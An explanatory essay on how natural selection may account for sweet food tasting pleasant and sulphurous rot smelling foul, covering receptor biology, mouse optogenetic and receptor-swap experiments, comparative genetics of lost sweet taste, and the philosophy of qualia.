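# Why food tastes good and rot smells bad: evolutionary explanations of how sensations feel

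## What needs explaining about a taste or a smell

Most people enjoy sweet food and recoil from the smell of rot. Biologists usually explain both reactions by natural selection. In our ancestors' diet, sweet food tended to contain sugar, which provides energy, and rotten-smelling food tended to contain bacteria and their poisons, so animals that sought out sugar and avoided rot left more offspring. Scientists and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about how much this explains. It accounts well for how animals behave toward sugar and rot, but it is much less clear whether it also explains why sugar tastes *nice* and rot smells *foul*.

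### From molecule to feeling

Tasting a ripe banana and smelling a rotten egg involve the same basic steps. Molecules bind to receptors, the receptors trigger brain activity that favours eating or turning away, and the person has an experience.

The banana's sweetness begins with the sugars glucose, fructose, and sucrose (table sugar), which is a glucose joined to a fructose. They dissolve in saliva and reach the taste buds, clusters of about 100 cells each. Some of these cells carry the sweet receptor, a protein complex in the outer membrane that changes shape when a sugar binds to it. Humans have one main sweet receptor, made of two proteins, TAS1R2 and TAS1R3, which must pair up to detect sweetness. Cornut, Belloir and colleagues (2026) report in *Sweet and umami TAS1R receptors* that cultured cells with both proteins respond to all the compounds that people find sweet, from fruit sugars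 to artificial sweeteners.

Bitterness takes many more receptors, about 25 in humans. The exact number varies because some of the genes work only in some people, and one gene that geneticists had long listed as defunct produces a working 26th receptor in some populations (Behrens and Schaefer, 2025, *Bitter taste receptors*). The receptors detect very different compounds. Quinine, caffeine, strychnine and magnesium sulphate have little in common except that they taste bitter.

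Sweet and bitter taste cells signal in the same way. When a molecule binds, calcium rises inside the cell, the cell releases ATP, and a nerve fibre fires. Most researchers now accept that each taste cell serves mainly one of the five basic tastes (sweet, salty, sour, bitter and the savoury taste umami) and that the signals travel to the brain along largely separate pathways. So sweet and bitter signals differ in which cells send them and where they go, not in their chemistry.

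A taste signal goes first to the brainstem, then through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the taste areas of the cortex. Connections run from there to the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, where taste combines with smell and helps make eating rewarding. Sweet signals engage the brain's reward pathways, and the person takes another bite. Bitter signals lead most animals to reject what is in their mouths.

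Much of a banana's flavour is smell. Odour molecules reach the nose from outside when a person sniffs, and from the mouth, through the back of the throat, when the person swallows or breathes out. Many of the odour molecules in ripe fruit are esters, a family of compounds that usually smell fruity or floral. Humans have about 400 working kinds of odorant receptor, which, unlike taste receptors, work in combination. *Decoding odor responses* describes how each kind responds to many molecules and each molecule activates several kinds, so the smell a person perceives depends on the whole pattern of active receptors. Small changes in a molecule can change its smell completely, and even mirror-image molecules may smell different. The set of working receptors also varies between people, which is why, according to *Smell Is Emotion*, coriander leaf smells herbal to some and soapy to others.

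The egg's smell comes largely from hydrogen sulphide, a gas that bacteria release when they break down amino acids containing sulphur, such as cysteine. Bacteria in the mouth do the same, which is one cause of bad breath. The gas is toxic in large amounts. *Microbiota and Malodor* gives the threshold for smelling it as about 4 nanomoles per litre. People need roughly 7 to 10 millimoles of sucrose per litre to taste it, a concentration about two million times higher, though this is a loose comparison between a gas in air and a sugar in water. Here too the response is quick and useful, since the person stops inhaling and moves away.

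There is also something it is like to taste the banana and to smell the egg. This felt quality, which philosophers also call phenomenal character or qualia, has two aspects that are easy to confuse. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. Sensory identity is what makes a taste sweet rather than salty, or a smell eggy rather than floral, whether or not anyone likes it. Rotten egg and sour milk are both unpleasant, but nobody would mistake one for the other. Similarly, most people find simple colours such as blue and green equally neutral but distinct.

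Listing the experience last does not settle whether it happens last or whether it affects behaviour. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls their hand away before feeling pain, so the pain does not cause that movement. The experience may still influence slower, more deliberate behaviour, such as choosing a second banana.

### Three questions

Someone who asks why sweet things taste good may have any of three questions in mind. The first, about behaviour, is why animals eat ripe fruit and avoid rotten eggs. The second, about the existence of experience, is why a person who eats the fruit or smells the egg feels anything at all. The third, about the character of the experience, is why the fruit is pleasant and the egg unpleasant, and why the fruit tastes sweet and the egg smells eggy instead of some other way.

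Nearly everyone accepts an evolutionary answer to the question about behaviour. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the standard view in *Structure and activation mechanism of human sweet taste receptor*, which is that the sweet receptor system evolved to prioritise energy-dense food. This explanation requires only that inherited differences in receptors and wiring lead to differences in survival. Biologists still argue over details, such as how much of our reaction to smells is learned, but not over its general form. Philosophers who disagree about much else can accept it because it makes no mention of feelings.

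The first dispute is over why experience exists at all. The philosopher David Chalmers separated the "easy" problems of consciousness, which concern abilities such as telling colours apart, directing attention or recalling a memory, from the "hard problem" of why any of this comes with experience. He argues that even a complete account of the abilities would not solve the hard problem. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, think this gives up too early. They compare consciousness to life, which once seemed to need a vital spark but which biologists came to understand as a collection of mechanisms. The comparison is encouraging, but they present it as a bet that consciousness will be explained in the same way.

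Explaining why consciousness exists would not explain why experiences feel the way they do. Even if someone showed that animals with a certain kind of brain must be conscious, we would still need to explain why sugar feels good to them. The argument would not rule out that they gulp down fruit while feeling disgust. Zietsch (2024), in *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness*, sets aside the hard problem to address this narrower puzzle, and concludes that none of the main theories of how mind relates to body allows natural selection to explain it in any straightforward way.

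Valence and sensory identity may need different explanations, so an account of why sugar tastes pleasant could succeed without explaining why it tastes sweet. Energy and pleasantness have at least an obvious link, since both are in some sense good for the animal, but energy has no such link to the particular quality of sweetness. An animal has to tell sugar from salt, so the two must taste different, but it is hard to see how natural selection could determine which of them gets which quality.

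### Function, adaptation and by-product

Much of the argument depends on the word "function", which biologists use in two senses. A trait's present causal role is what it does now. Its evolutionary function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The two are often the same, as with a pigeon's flight feathers, but Fitch and colleagues give the ostrich as an exception. Ostriches descend from birds that flew. Selection shaped their wing feathers for flight, but the feathers no longer serve that purpose and may now help with temperature control or display.

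The present effect of a taste can differ from its evolutionary function. On the usual account, the sweet receptor evolved to detect sugar as a source of energy. Sucralose, an artificial sweetener about 600 times as sweet as sucrose, activates the same receptor at doses that supply almost no energy. The receptor's evolutionary function has not changed, but when someone has a diet drink, its effect is to make water taste good. What a pleasant taste does for a person today is therefore good evidence of why it evolved, but not proof.

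An adaptation is a trait that spread because it raised survival or reproduction. A by-product is a trait that spread because it came with another trait that selection favoured, not because it was useful itself. Zietsch gives the example of nipples, which are an adaptation for feeding infants in women and a by-product of that adaptation in men. Evolution therefore explains men's nipples too, through the usefulness of women's.

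A trait can accompany an adaptation in every case and still be a by-product. In *Consciousness at sea*, Mikhalevich (2025) imagines that all feathers were blue because of some quirk of development. Every flying bird would then have blue feathers, but blueness would not be part of the adaptation for flight, because wings of another colour would work just as well. The test is to imagine changing the property while holding the rest fixed, and see whether the useful effect remains. For a banana, the question is whether an animal would eat less fruit if the taste were not pleasant, or if the animal felt nothing. This is hard to judge, because nobody knows how to change the feeling and keep the brain the same.

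Anyone who calls a trait a by-product has to say which other trait selection did favour and how development ties the two together, which can take more work than telling a story about usefulness. Mikhalevich, following the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, therefore rejects the view that by-product explanations are just what remains when someone has failed to find a use for a trait. By-products may also acquire a use later. Feelings could have begun as a side effect of some other process and then come to guide choices, in which case the answer to whether they are an adaptation or a by-product would change over time.

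These distinctions matter for taste because selection for valence might not be selection for feeling. Some authors allow that valence can be unconscious. The neuroscientists Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt describe a circuit in sea slugs and their relatives that labels incoming signals as rewarding or aversive and steers the animal accordingly. They suspect that the circuit has too few neurons to produce a felt emotion. If they are right, a nervous system can mark food as good without the food feeling good. On other accounts, valence is itself a felt quality, so the sea slug either has feelings or has no valence. Mikhalevich concludes that showing valence to be an adaptation does not show that conscious experience is one. A theory must also show that the two belong to a single trait, or that the experience made its own contribution.

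### Whether a feeling can do anything

Natural selection can favour a trait only through its effects on the body and on behaviour. If the pleasantness of sugar is an adaptation, then it must at some time have affected what animals did. Whether it could have done so depends on how experience is related to the brain, and three views of that relation come up often in the debate.

Physicalism is the view that everything is physical, including experience. Dualism is the view that experience is not physical, and its interactionist form adds that experience affects the body. Epiphenomenalism is the view that the brain causes experiences but experiences have no physical effects. Thomas Huxley, who held this view, compared experiences to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the engine's work.

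A physicalist who identifies the pleasure of the banana with a brain process can say that the pleasure has whatever effects the process has. An interactionist can say that selection favoured animals whose feelings steered them well, but must deny that physical causes are enough to explain what bodies do. Neither reply yet explains why the state that makes an animal eat should be a *pleasant* one. Epiphenomenalists, who hold that feelings have no effects, can give neither reply. They can still accept the whole evolutionary account of behaviour because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) points out, selection can work on the neural causes of behaviour and the experiences will come along with them. On their view every feeling is a by-product, like men's nipples. William James objected that such feelings would have no reason to be pleasant when things were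 going well for the body and unpleasant when they were not.

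## Why sweet food is rewarding and bitter food is rejected

Taste lets an animal judge food before swallowing it, which helps it find sugar and avoid poison. Many plants make alkaloids and other compounds that harm the nerves, heart or gut of animals that eat them, and a large share of these compounds taste bitter. An animal born liking sweetness and disliking bitterness therefore feeds better from its first meal, and it avoids many poisons without having to learn from an illness that might kill it.

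The receptors look well suited to this job. Yarmolinsky, Zuker and Ryba (2009) argue in *Common Sense about Taste* that the taste system exists mainly to determine whether an animal swallows something or spits it out. Sweet receptors are so insensitive that they do not reach their maximum response below nutritionally important concentrations, which lets an animal tell a richer source from a poorer one. Bitter compounds trigger rejection at much lower concentrations, which makes sense if a small dose can kill. Each bitter cell also carries most bitter receptor types, so very different poisons set off the same cells, and rodents in behavioural tests cannot tell one bitter compound from another. Charles Zuker, whose laboratory did much of this work, explained why animals do not need to in the 2004 feature *Taste Perception*: "We just need to know if something is bitter to avoid death."

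An adaptive explanation is easy to fit to facts that are already known, but this one also makes predictions that could have failed. Animals that have had no chance to learn the reactions to sweet and bitter food should still show them, and the reactions should change when a species changes its diet.

### Moving receptors between taste cells

A mouse's attraction to sugar might depend on the sugar itself, the receptor that detects it, or the cell that carries the receptor. Zuker's group and Nicholas Ryba's distinguished between these possibilities by putting receptors in cells that do not normally carry them. Grace Zhao and colleagues published the first experiment in 2003. The same researchers describe the procedure in a patent application, *Mammalian T1R3 sweet taste receptors* (Erlenbach, Ryba and colleagues, 2007).

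Researchers bred mice whose sweet cells could make a modified opioid receptor, which has no role in taste and responds only to a synthetic drug, in this case spiradoline. Normal mice are indifferent to spiradoline in water. The cells made the receptor only after the mice had eaten doxycycline, an antibiotic that switched the gene on, so the researchers could test the same mice before and after. After three days of doxycycline, the mice became strongly attracted to spiradoline at nanomolar concentrations (billionths of a mole per litre).

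The comparison mice ignored spiradoline even at 100 times the concentration that attracted the others. Some had the opioid receptor gene but received no doxycycline, and others received doxycycline but lacked the gene. Spiradoline is an opioid and acts on the brain, so if its effects there had attracted the mice, the comparison mice should have wanted it too. All the groups reacted normally to table sugar.

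The researchers also gave mice the human version of TAS1R2, one of the two proteins that make up the sweet receptor. These mice became attracted to aspartame, a sweet compound from liquorice and two intensely sweet plant proteins, which don't normally attract rodents. They remained indifferent to neohesperidin dihydrochalcone, another strong sweetener, which cultured cells responded to only when both receptor proteins were human. So the receptor determines which chemicals attract the animal.

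Mueller and colleagues extended the comparison to bitter cells in 2005. Yarmolinsky and colleagues set the two studies side by side:

| Receptor that researchers added | Cells that made it | Compound | How the mice reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified opioid receptor | Sweet | Spiradoline | Strong attraction |
| Modified opioid receptor | Bitter | Spiradoline | Strong avoidance |
| Bitter receptor | Sweet | The bitter compound it detects | Strong attraction |

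The same drug, acting on the same receptor, attracted mice or repelled them depending on which cells it activated. A normally repellent compound became attractive when it activated sweet-sensing cells.

Yarmolinsky and colleagues conclude that learning plays no part, since the mice grew up without the new receptors, which appeared only shortly before the tests. That rules out learning about spiradoline, but the mice could still have learned that activity in their sweet cells comes before a meal. They had tasted sugar with those cells all their lives, starting with their mother's milk. Ruling out that kind of learning takes mice that have never tasted anything sweet.

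### Stimulating the taste cortex with light

In *Sweet and bitter taste in the brain of awake behaving animals* (2015), Peng, Gillis-Smith and colleagues activated taste neurons in the brains of mice without stimulating the tongue. In a mouse's taste cortex, the neurons for sweet and for bitter lie in two fields about two millimetres apart. The researchers injected one field or the other with a virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive protein, so that light from an optical fibre made the neurons there fire.

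The mice then licked at a spout that gave only water. In 34 thirsty mice, light on the bitter field came on when the tongue touched the spout, and licking fell sharply. Under strong light, the animals made the faces that mice make at bitter food, some gagged, and they tried to clean their mouths although they had tasted only water. The sweet field was tested in 31 mice that had already drunk enough to have little interest in water. The light stayed on only while a mouse kept licking, and the mice licked far more than without it. The light could also outweigh a real taste. Mice with light on the sweet field drank a quinine solution they would otherwise have avoided, and light on the bitter field suppressed their liking for an artificial sweetener.

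In another test, which involved no drinking, the mice moved freely between two chambers for about a week, and light came on whenever they were in one of them. Afterwards, with the light off, 13 mice with light-sensitive sweet fields spent more time in that chamber, and 15 with light-sensitive bitter fields avoided it. When the researchers moved the light to the opposite chamber for some of the mice, their preferences switched too. Activity in the sweet field is therefore rewarding in the psychological sense that animals return to where they experienced it.

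To test whether these responses are learned, Peng and colleagues used mice that had never tasted sweet or bitter because they lack TRPM5, a protein that taste cells need to pass on both signals. Light on the bitter field still made nine of these mice lick less, and light on the sweet field made ten others lick more. The mice could not have learned these responses from earlier experience of sweetness or bitterness, a possibility that the receptor experiments had left open.

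The researchers also tested whether the light produced something like sweetness or only a general attraction. They trained mice to lick after tasting quinine or weak salt and to hold back after tasting sweetener. Mice like both weak salt and sweetener, so they could not solve the task by separating tastes they liked from tastes they disliked. When eight trained mice then tasted salt while light shone on the sweet field, they held back, as they had learned to do for sweetness. In a matching experiment the rule for bitterness was to lick, and light on the bitter field made the mice lick, which is evidence that they were not simply holding back from anything unfamiliar. When a drug silenced the bitter field, mice failed to recognise bitter compounds but still recognised sweet ones, and when it silenced the sweet field, they failed to recognise sweet compounds but still recognised bitter ones.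 Both abilities came back as the drug wore off.

The researchers did not assign the mice to groups at random and knew which group each mouse was in. These weaknesses probably matter less here than in many studies, since software counted the licks and the effects were large. Animals without a working cortex still accept sweet liquids and reject bitter ones, so the cortex is not the only route to these reactions.

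### Newborn babies

Researchers can't raise children without sweet tastes or manipulate their taste cortex, as they can with animals, so the closest human evidence comes from babies who have barely eaten. In the 1970s the Israeli researcher Jacob Steiner put drops of sweet, sour and bitter solutions on the tongues of newborns, many only hours old and not yet fed, and photographed their faces. Sweet drops relaxed the babies' faces and made them lick and suck, and sometimes produced something like a smile. Bitter drops made them gape, turn down the corners of their mouths and push the liquid out.

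Diana Rosenstein and Harriet Oster repeated the test in 1988 with twelve babies about two hours old, using a detailed scoring system for facial movements. They too found that babies reacted differently to sweet drops than to the rest, and that they moved the lower face differently for sour and bitter drops. Newborns have some experience of taste, because a fetus swallows amniotic fluid, which contains some sugar and traces of what the mother has eaten. But they already gape at bitter drops, though they have had little chance before birth to learn that bitterness is associated with poison.

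### Species that lost or regained sweetness

If animals like sugar because it provides energy, the liking should fade in species that have stopped eating sugar. Mutations that break the sweet receptor gene arise in every species, but they can spread freely only where sugar doesn't matter, because elsewhere the animals that carry them feed worse and leave fewer offspring.

Cats are the best-known case. Yarmolinsky and colleagues report that a mutation in the gene for TAS1R2 early in the cat family's evolution eliminated all sweet taste, which explains why cats of every kind are indifferent to sugar. The mutation removed 247 letters of DNA and appears in tigers and cheetahs as well as house cats. But all cats inherited it from a common ancestor, so the whole family counts as a single event, which could be a coincidence.

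Peihua Jiang, Gary Beauchamp and colleagues therefore sequenced the same gene in twelve other members of the order Carnivora, and reported the results in 2012. Seven of the twelve had a broken copy, including the spotted hyena, an otter, a sea lion and two kinds of seal. All seven live on meat or fish. The mutations differed, so the gene had broken several times independently. The researchers also offered sweet solutions to two of the species. Spectacled bears, which eat plants and have a working gene, preferred them, but Asian small-clawed otters, which have a broken copy, showed no preference. Seals and sea lions swallow much of their prey whole and may have little use for taste, so they are weaker evidence about sugar in particular than the hyena is. The genes also don't show whether the meat diet or the loss of sweet taste came first.

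Birds long ago lost TAS1R2, part of the sweet receptor in mammals, and chickens take little interest in sugar. Hummingbirds, which live largely on nectar, evolved a new way to taste it. In 2014 Maude Baldwin and colleagues put the savoury receptors of chickens and hummingbirds, which pair TAS1R1 with TAS1R3, into cultured cells. The chicken's receptor responded to amino acids, the building blocks of protein, but not to sugar, while the hummingbird's responded strongly to sugar. By swapping parts between the two, the researchers found a set of 19 changes that gave the chicken's receptor some response to sugar. In line with these results, hummingbirds at feeders drank sugar solutions eagerly but treated aspartame, which does not activate their receptor, much like plain water. Later research found that songbirds also detect sugar with the savoury receptor, through different mutations.

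According to Yarmolinsky and colleagues, the pair of proteins that detects sugar in mammals detects amino acids in fish, so it must have switched to sugar after vertebrates left the water. They also point out that insects evolved their taste organs separately from vertebrates and ended up with a similar layout, in which some cells trigger feeding and others trigger rejection.

Losses of sweet taste cluster in animals that no longer eat sugar, and the best-studied recovery came in a bird that lives on it. This pattern would be hard to explain as chance. The cat's case also shows that sweetness is not a property of sugar itself, since syrup puts the same molecules on a cat's tongue as on a child's, but only the child tastes sweetness.

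### The sugar signal from the gut

Sweetness in the mouth is only a sign that food contains energy, and the gut later provides a better one. In 2020 Hwei-Ee Tan, Zuker and colleagues gave mice a two-day choice between a glucose solution and acesulfame K, a calorie-free artificial sweetener. The concentrations were 600 millimoles per litre of glucose and 30 of the sweetener, according to the review *Learning of food preferences*. The mice drank about the same amount of each at first, but strongly preferred the glucose by the end.

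The researchers traced the preference for sugar over sweetener to a pathway that starts in the intestine. Sugar there activates the vagus nerve, which runs from the gut to the brainstem and excites a particular group of neurons there. Glucose infused into the intestine activated those neurons, but the sweetener acesulfame K did not, and cutting the vagus nerve in the neck stopped the response. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* reports that when the researchers silenced parts of the pathway, mice no longer developed the preference for sugar but were as attracted to sweetness as before. The inborn attraction to sweet taste and the learned preference for sugar therefore depend on different circuits.

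Erlenbach and colleagues noticed that mice without working sweet receptors came to prefer very concentrated sugar water if they had it for long enough. They suspected that the mice had learned to recognise it by smell or texture, and treated this as a problem to avoid when designing experiments. A signal from the gut may explain why the mice learned to prefer it.

The gut pathway also predicts energy rather than measuring it directly. It responds to MDG, a glucose-like compound that the intestine's glucose transporter carries but the body cannot burn. Fructose does provide energy, but the intestinal cells that signal the vagus nerve do not respond to it. Other signals seem to track energy itself more closely. In *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*, mice preferred flavours that researchers had paired with glucose in the stomach much more than flavours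 paired with MDG. Glucose in the vein from the gut to the liver also raised dopamine in the brain's reward circuits, but MDG did not.

Researchers disagree about how much of this depends on the vagus nerve. *Learning of food preferences* lists several studies in which rodents still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons had cut the branches of the vagus nerve below the diaphragm. *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* reports recordings from anaesthetised mice in which the nerve also fired when sweeteners such as sucralose reached the small intestine. The difference between sugar and sweetener must then lie in which gut cells and nerve fibres respond, or in how they respond. The gut also has sweet receptors, but Cornut and colleagues note that their role there is not fully clear.

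On the adaptive account, the gut signal is useful because an animal that relied on taste alone would keep choosing anything that activated its sweet receptors, however little energy it provided. With both signals, the animal can judge food quickly by taste and correct that judgment over the following hours, much as nausea after a meal can put it off the meal's flavour. Most of this evidence comes from rodents. The review *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* notes that sweetness and calories reinforce choices separately in animals, but cautions that nobody has established that the same mechanisms determine what children eat.

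### Harmless bitterness and empty sweetness

Many bitter compounds are harmless, and some foods that contain them are good for us. People value the bitterness of beer and extra virgin olive oil, and most can tolerate weak bitterness, according to *Potential of Bitter Medicinal Plants*. People also inherit different sensitivities to bitterness. Those with one version of the receptor TAS2R38 find phenylthiocarbamide extremely bitter at concentrations that people with the other version cannot taste, according to *Expression and Functional Activity of the Human Bitter Taste Receptor TAS2R38*.

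The evolutionary account is consistent with animals rejecting some harmless bitter plants, because eating a poison does far more harm than missing a meal. Suppose a bitter plant is poisonous with probability *p*, poisoning does the animal harm *C*, and a safe meal gives it benefit *B*. Refusing the plant is better whenever *p* × *C* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *B* / (*B* + *C*). If poisoning does a hundred times as much harm as a meal does good, refusing is better once about one bitter plant in a hundred is poisonous.

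This makes the account hard to refute with examples of harmless food, so a better test is whether sensitivity to bitterness is related to danger. The biologist John Glendinning examined this in 1994, with mixed results. If bitterness measured toxicity, animals should detect the most poisonous compounds at the lowest concentrations, but they did not. When he compared 30 species of mammal, however, sensitivity to quinine seemed to follow diet. Meat-eaters were the most sensitive, followed by omnivores, grazers, and finally animals that browse on shrubs and trees. A browser that refused every bitter leaf would starve, whereas a carnivore loses almost nothing by refusing bitter food. *Behavioral genetics and taste* likewise reports a strong correlation across animals between sensitivity to bitterness and tolerance of toxic compounds. Selection seems to have adjusted how readily a species refuses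 bitter food according to what else it can eat, rather than making bitterness a precise gauge of poison.

Sweetness can also be misleading. Ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of many antifreezes, tastes sweet and can kill. Artificial sweeteners supply almost no energy. Two of them, saccharin and acesulfame K, also activate bitter receptors at high concentrations, which may be why people notice an aftertaste. We would expect sweetness to mislead us in these ways if we evolved to respond to a receptor's activity. Our ancestors met almost nothing that activated the sweet receptor strongly but contained no energy, so natural selection had little chance to correct the error.

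The most common problem today is eating too much real sugar. When people found concentrated sugar mainly in ripe fruit and honey, eating plenty whenever they could was probably a good policy. Now that sugar is easy to get, the same liking can clearly do harm, and the World Health Organization advises people to get less than a tenth of their energy from added sugars and the sugars in honey and fruit juice. Some of the harm may come quickly. In *High-Sugar Consumption Induces Anxiety-Like Behavior via Activating the Glutamatergic Neurons*, mice became more anxious in behavioural tests after two weeks of sugary drinks, but not after the artificial sweetener acesulfame K, though this is only weak evidence about people.

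Biologists call this a mismatch. The idea is easy to abuse, because almost any harmful trait might have been useful once if nobody has to show when or how. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that their colleagues too often accepted an evolutionary explanation because it was plausible, and looked for another plausible one if the first failed. The same complaint would apply to the account of sweetness if the modern sugar problem were its only support. But the account had already led people to expect broken sweet receptors in animals that eat no sugar and working ones in animals that live on it, and genetic studies that could have found otherwise mostly confirmed this. The case for bitterness is weaker, because Glendinning's first prediction failed and the account was then amended.

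Selection can explain the wiring of taste, including which cells carry receptors for sugar, which carry receptors for plant toxins, and why activity in the first set leads to eating and in the second to rejection. Zhao and colleagues suggested that activating the sugar-sensing cells in people, through any receptor, would produce a sweet taste. That may well be true, but they measured how much mice drank, not what people experience.

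## Why sulphurous and rotten smells repel

Unlike taste, smell can warn an animal about food before it takes a bite. Rotten food smells because bacteria are feeding on it. They break its proteins into amino acids and then into smaller molecules, many of which evaporate. Two of the amino acids, cysteine and methionine, contain sulphur. Bacteria make hydrogen sulphide from cysteine, and methanethiol, which smells of rotten cabbage, from methionine. Methanethiol is a thiol, a compound in which a sulphur atom is bonded to a hydrogen atom. Thiols typically smell strong at very low concentrations.

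Other compounds that smell of decay contain no sulphur. Bacteria make putrescine and cadaverine, which smell of rotting flesh, by removing the acid group from amino acids. Trimethylamine smells of old fish, and butyric acid smells of rancid butter and vomit.

Infected wounds give off many of the same compounds. Liegenfeld, Stuermer and colleagues (2026) link the sulphurous smell of some wounds to dimethyl trisulphide from *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of wound infection, in *Microbial volatile organic compounds and olfactory receptors in wound malodor*. Tissue that dies without bacteria gives off mainly ammonia and aldehydes, which smell fainter and more stale or fatty. A strong sulphurous smell from flesh is therefore a sign of bacteria.

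Bacteria in the gut carry out similar reactions, so faeces smell sulphurous too. *Relevance to Public Health*, a chapter of a US government profile of hydrogen sulphide, reports that the gas can make up a tenth of intestinal gas, and gives a concentration of 18 parts per million in the flatus of people on a normal diet. Faeces spread parasites and gut infections, so keeping away from the smell would help protect an animal from these as well as from bad food.

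A sulphurous smell is an imperfect sign that food is unsafe. *Salmonella* can make chicken dangerous without changing its smell, and much wholesome food contains sulphur compounds. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Sulfur-Containing Aroma Compounds in Foods*, identified 54 that contribute substantially to the aroma of 221 food samples. Methanethiol was among the most widespread, occurring in coffee, dairy products, baked foods, meat and fruit. Some of these compounds form during cooking, without bacteria.

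### An alarm that fails at high concentrations

People can smell hydrogen sulphide at very low concentrations, though their sensitivity varies widely. ATSDR, the US agency that assesses the health effects of toxic substances, puts the threshold between 0.0005 and 0.3 ppm. The figure of 4 nanomoles per litre given earlier is about 0.1 ppm.

The best comparison between compounds comes from Yoshio Nagata, who measured odour thresholds in Japan over 12 years. Each member of a small trained panel sniffed three bags, only one of which contained the odour, and Nagata diluted it until they could no longer pick it out. Williams and Ringsdorf analysed his results for 223 compounds in *Human odour thresholds are tuned to atmospheric chemical lifetimes* (2020). The thresholds vary more than a millionfold. People detect sulphur compounds at the lowest concentrations and alkanes, the simple hydrocarbons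 found in petrol, at the highest.

Hydrogen sulphide is also poisonous, and its smell can warn people if the gas builds up slowly. ATSDR's *Hydrogen Sulfide* fact sheet gives 100 ppm as the level that US officials consider immediately dangerous to life or health, and even the least sensitive people in ATSDR's range can smell the gas at about a three-hundredth of that concentration. But at 100 ppm or more, according to ATSDR, the gas can paralyse the sense of smell, so someone who climbs into a tank already full of it may smell nothing.

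The smell of hydrogen sulfide also fades at lower concentrations if a person stays in the gas, so OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, tells workers not to rely on smell to show whether the gas is still there. OSHA's *Hydrogen Sulfide* page reports that the gas killed 46 workers between 2011 and 2017. This kind of fading is normally useful, because a person who stops noticing a constant smell can still notice a new one.

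If the aversion evolved, it probably did so because it protected our ancestors from the sources of hydrogen sulphide rather than the gas itself. A rotten egg releases far too little of the gas to poison anyone, but eating the egg may make them ill. People meet dangerous concentrations mainly in sewers, manure pits and industrial tanks, which are too recent to have shaped the aversion much.

### The receptors and the part played by copper

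Fukutani, Abe and colleagues (2023), in *Antagonistic interactions between odorants alter human odor perception*, tested odorant receptors in cultured cells and found human ones that respond to methanethiol and hydrogen sulphide. Fukutani (2023), in a Japanese report on breast cancer cells, reports that three of about 400 human receptors responded to hydrogen sulphide, namely OR2T11, OR2T6 and OR2T1. An earlier test had found that OR2T11 did not respond to the gas. The results may differ because Fukutani's group exposed the cells to odours as vapour, much as they reach the nose.

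The same team found that beta-ionone, which smells of violets, blocks these receptors. People who smelled it together with methanethiol found the methanethiol weaker and less unpleasant. When the researchers delivered the two compounds to different nostrils, beta-ionone had no such effect, so it probably worked by blocking receptors in the nose rather than by ordinary masking, in which the brain registers both smells and the nicer one dominates. Because the smell became both weaker and less unpleasant, the experiment doesn't show that either can change without the other.

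Thiols are easy to smell partly because of their chemistry. A thiol has the structure of an alcohol with a sulphur atom in place of the oxygen, and Hu and colleagues note that this change often makes the smell orders of magnitude stronger. In 1978 the chemist Robert Crabtree suggested that copper in smell receptors could explain this. Sulphur binds tightly to copper, so a receptor with a copper ion where odours attach would catch thiols at concentrations too low for it to catch most other molecules.

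The first good evidence that copper helps animals smell thiols came from a mouse receptor, mOR244-3. It responds to (methylthio)methanethiol, or MTMT, a strong-smelling thiol in the urine of male mice. Of the metal ions researchers tested, only copper made the receptor respond strongly to a few parts per billion of MTMT. The response disappeared when they added a chemical that binds copper and makes it unavailable to the receptor. Mice injected with this chemical could no longer pick out MTMT in a smell test, so copper matters in living animals as well as in cultured cells.

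Human OR2T11 also needs copper to respond strongly to thiols. It detects straight-chain thiols with one to four carbon atoms and some branched ones with five, but not longer ones, which suggests that odour molecules have to fit into a small pocket in the receptor. The thiols it detects include methanethiol, which has one carbon atom, and ethanethiol, one of the compounds that gas companies add to natural gas so that people notice leaks.

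Copper does not help every receptor that detects thiols. Haag, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *Copper-mediated thiol potentiation*, compared human receptors that detect few odours with ones that detect many. OR2M3 had responded to only one of about 190 important food odours, a thiol from heated onions, and copper strengthened that response. Copper made no difference to OR2W1, which detects thiols among many other compounds. Nobody has yet determined the structure of a thiol receptor by experiment, so researchers infer where the copper sits in these receptors from computer models and from the effect of changing single amino acids.

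### Decay, predators, fire or chemistry

Researchers have proposed several reasons why noses are so sensitive to sulphur, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Proposed reason for the sensitivity | What we should expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Decay | Animals that noticed rot avoided illness | Low thresholds for the gases that bacteria release from protein |
| Predators | The urine and scent glands of meat-eaters contain sulphur compounds | Prey more sensitive than animals that these predators do not hunt |
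| Fire | Burning plants release sulphur compounds | Thresholds suited to detecting smoke from a distance |
| Chemistry | Sulphur binds strongly to copper in receptors | High sensitivity in species with different enemies and diets |

Sarrafchi, Odhammer and colleagues (2013) tested the predator explanation in *Olfactory Sensitivity for Six Predator Odorants in CD-1 Mice, Human Subjects*. They measured how well six mice, four spider monkeys and twelve people could smell six sulphur compounds from animals such as stoats, cats, skunks and foxes. These small predators hunt mice but not monkeys or people, so mice should have been the most sensitive to all six compounds. Mice were more sensitive than people to four of them and less sensitive to the other two. People and monkeys differed in sensitivity to only two.

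Other details also fit the predator explanation poorly. The mice did worst on 2-propylthietane, which comes from stoats, ferrets and weasels. The lowest threshold of any mouse, well under one part per trillion, was for a thiol from skunks, which live in the Americas, whereas house mice evolved in Asia. All three species generally detected the sulphur compounds at lower concentrations than other odours, as the chemical explanation predicts. The comparison between species is rough, though, because the mice licked a tube for water when they smelled something and the people sniffed from squeeze bottles.

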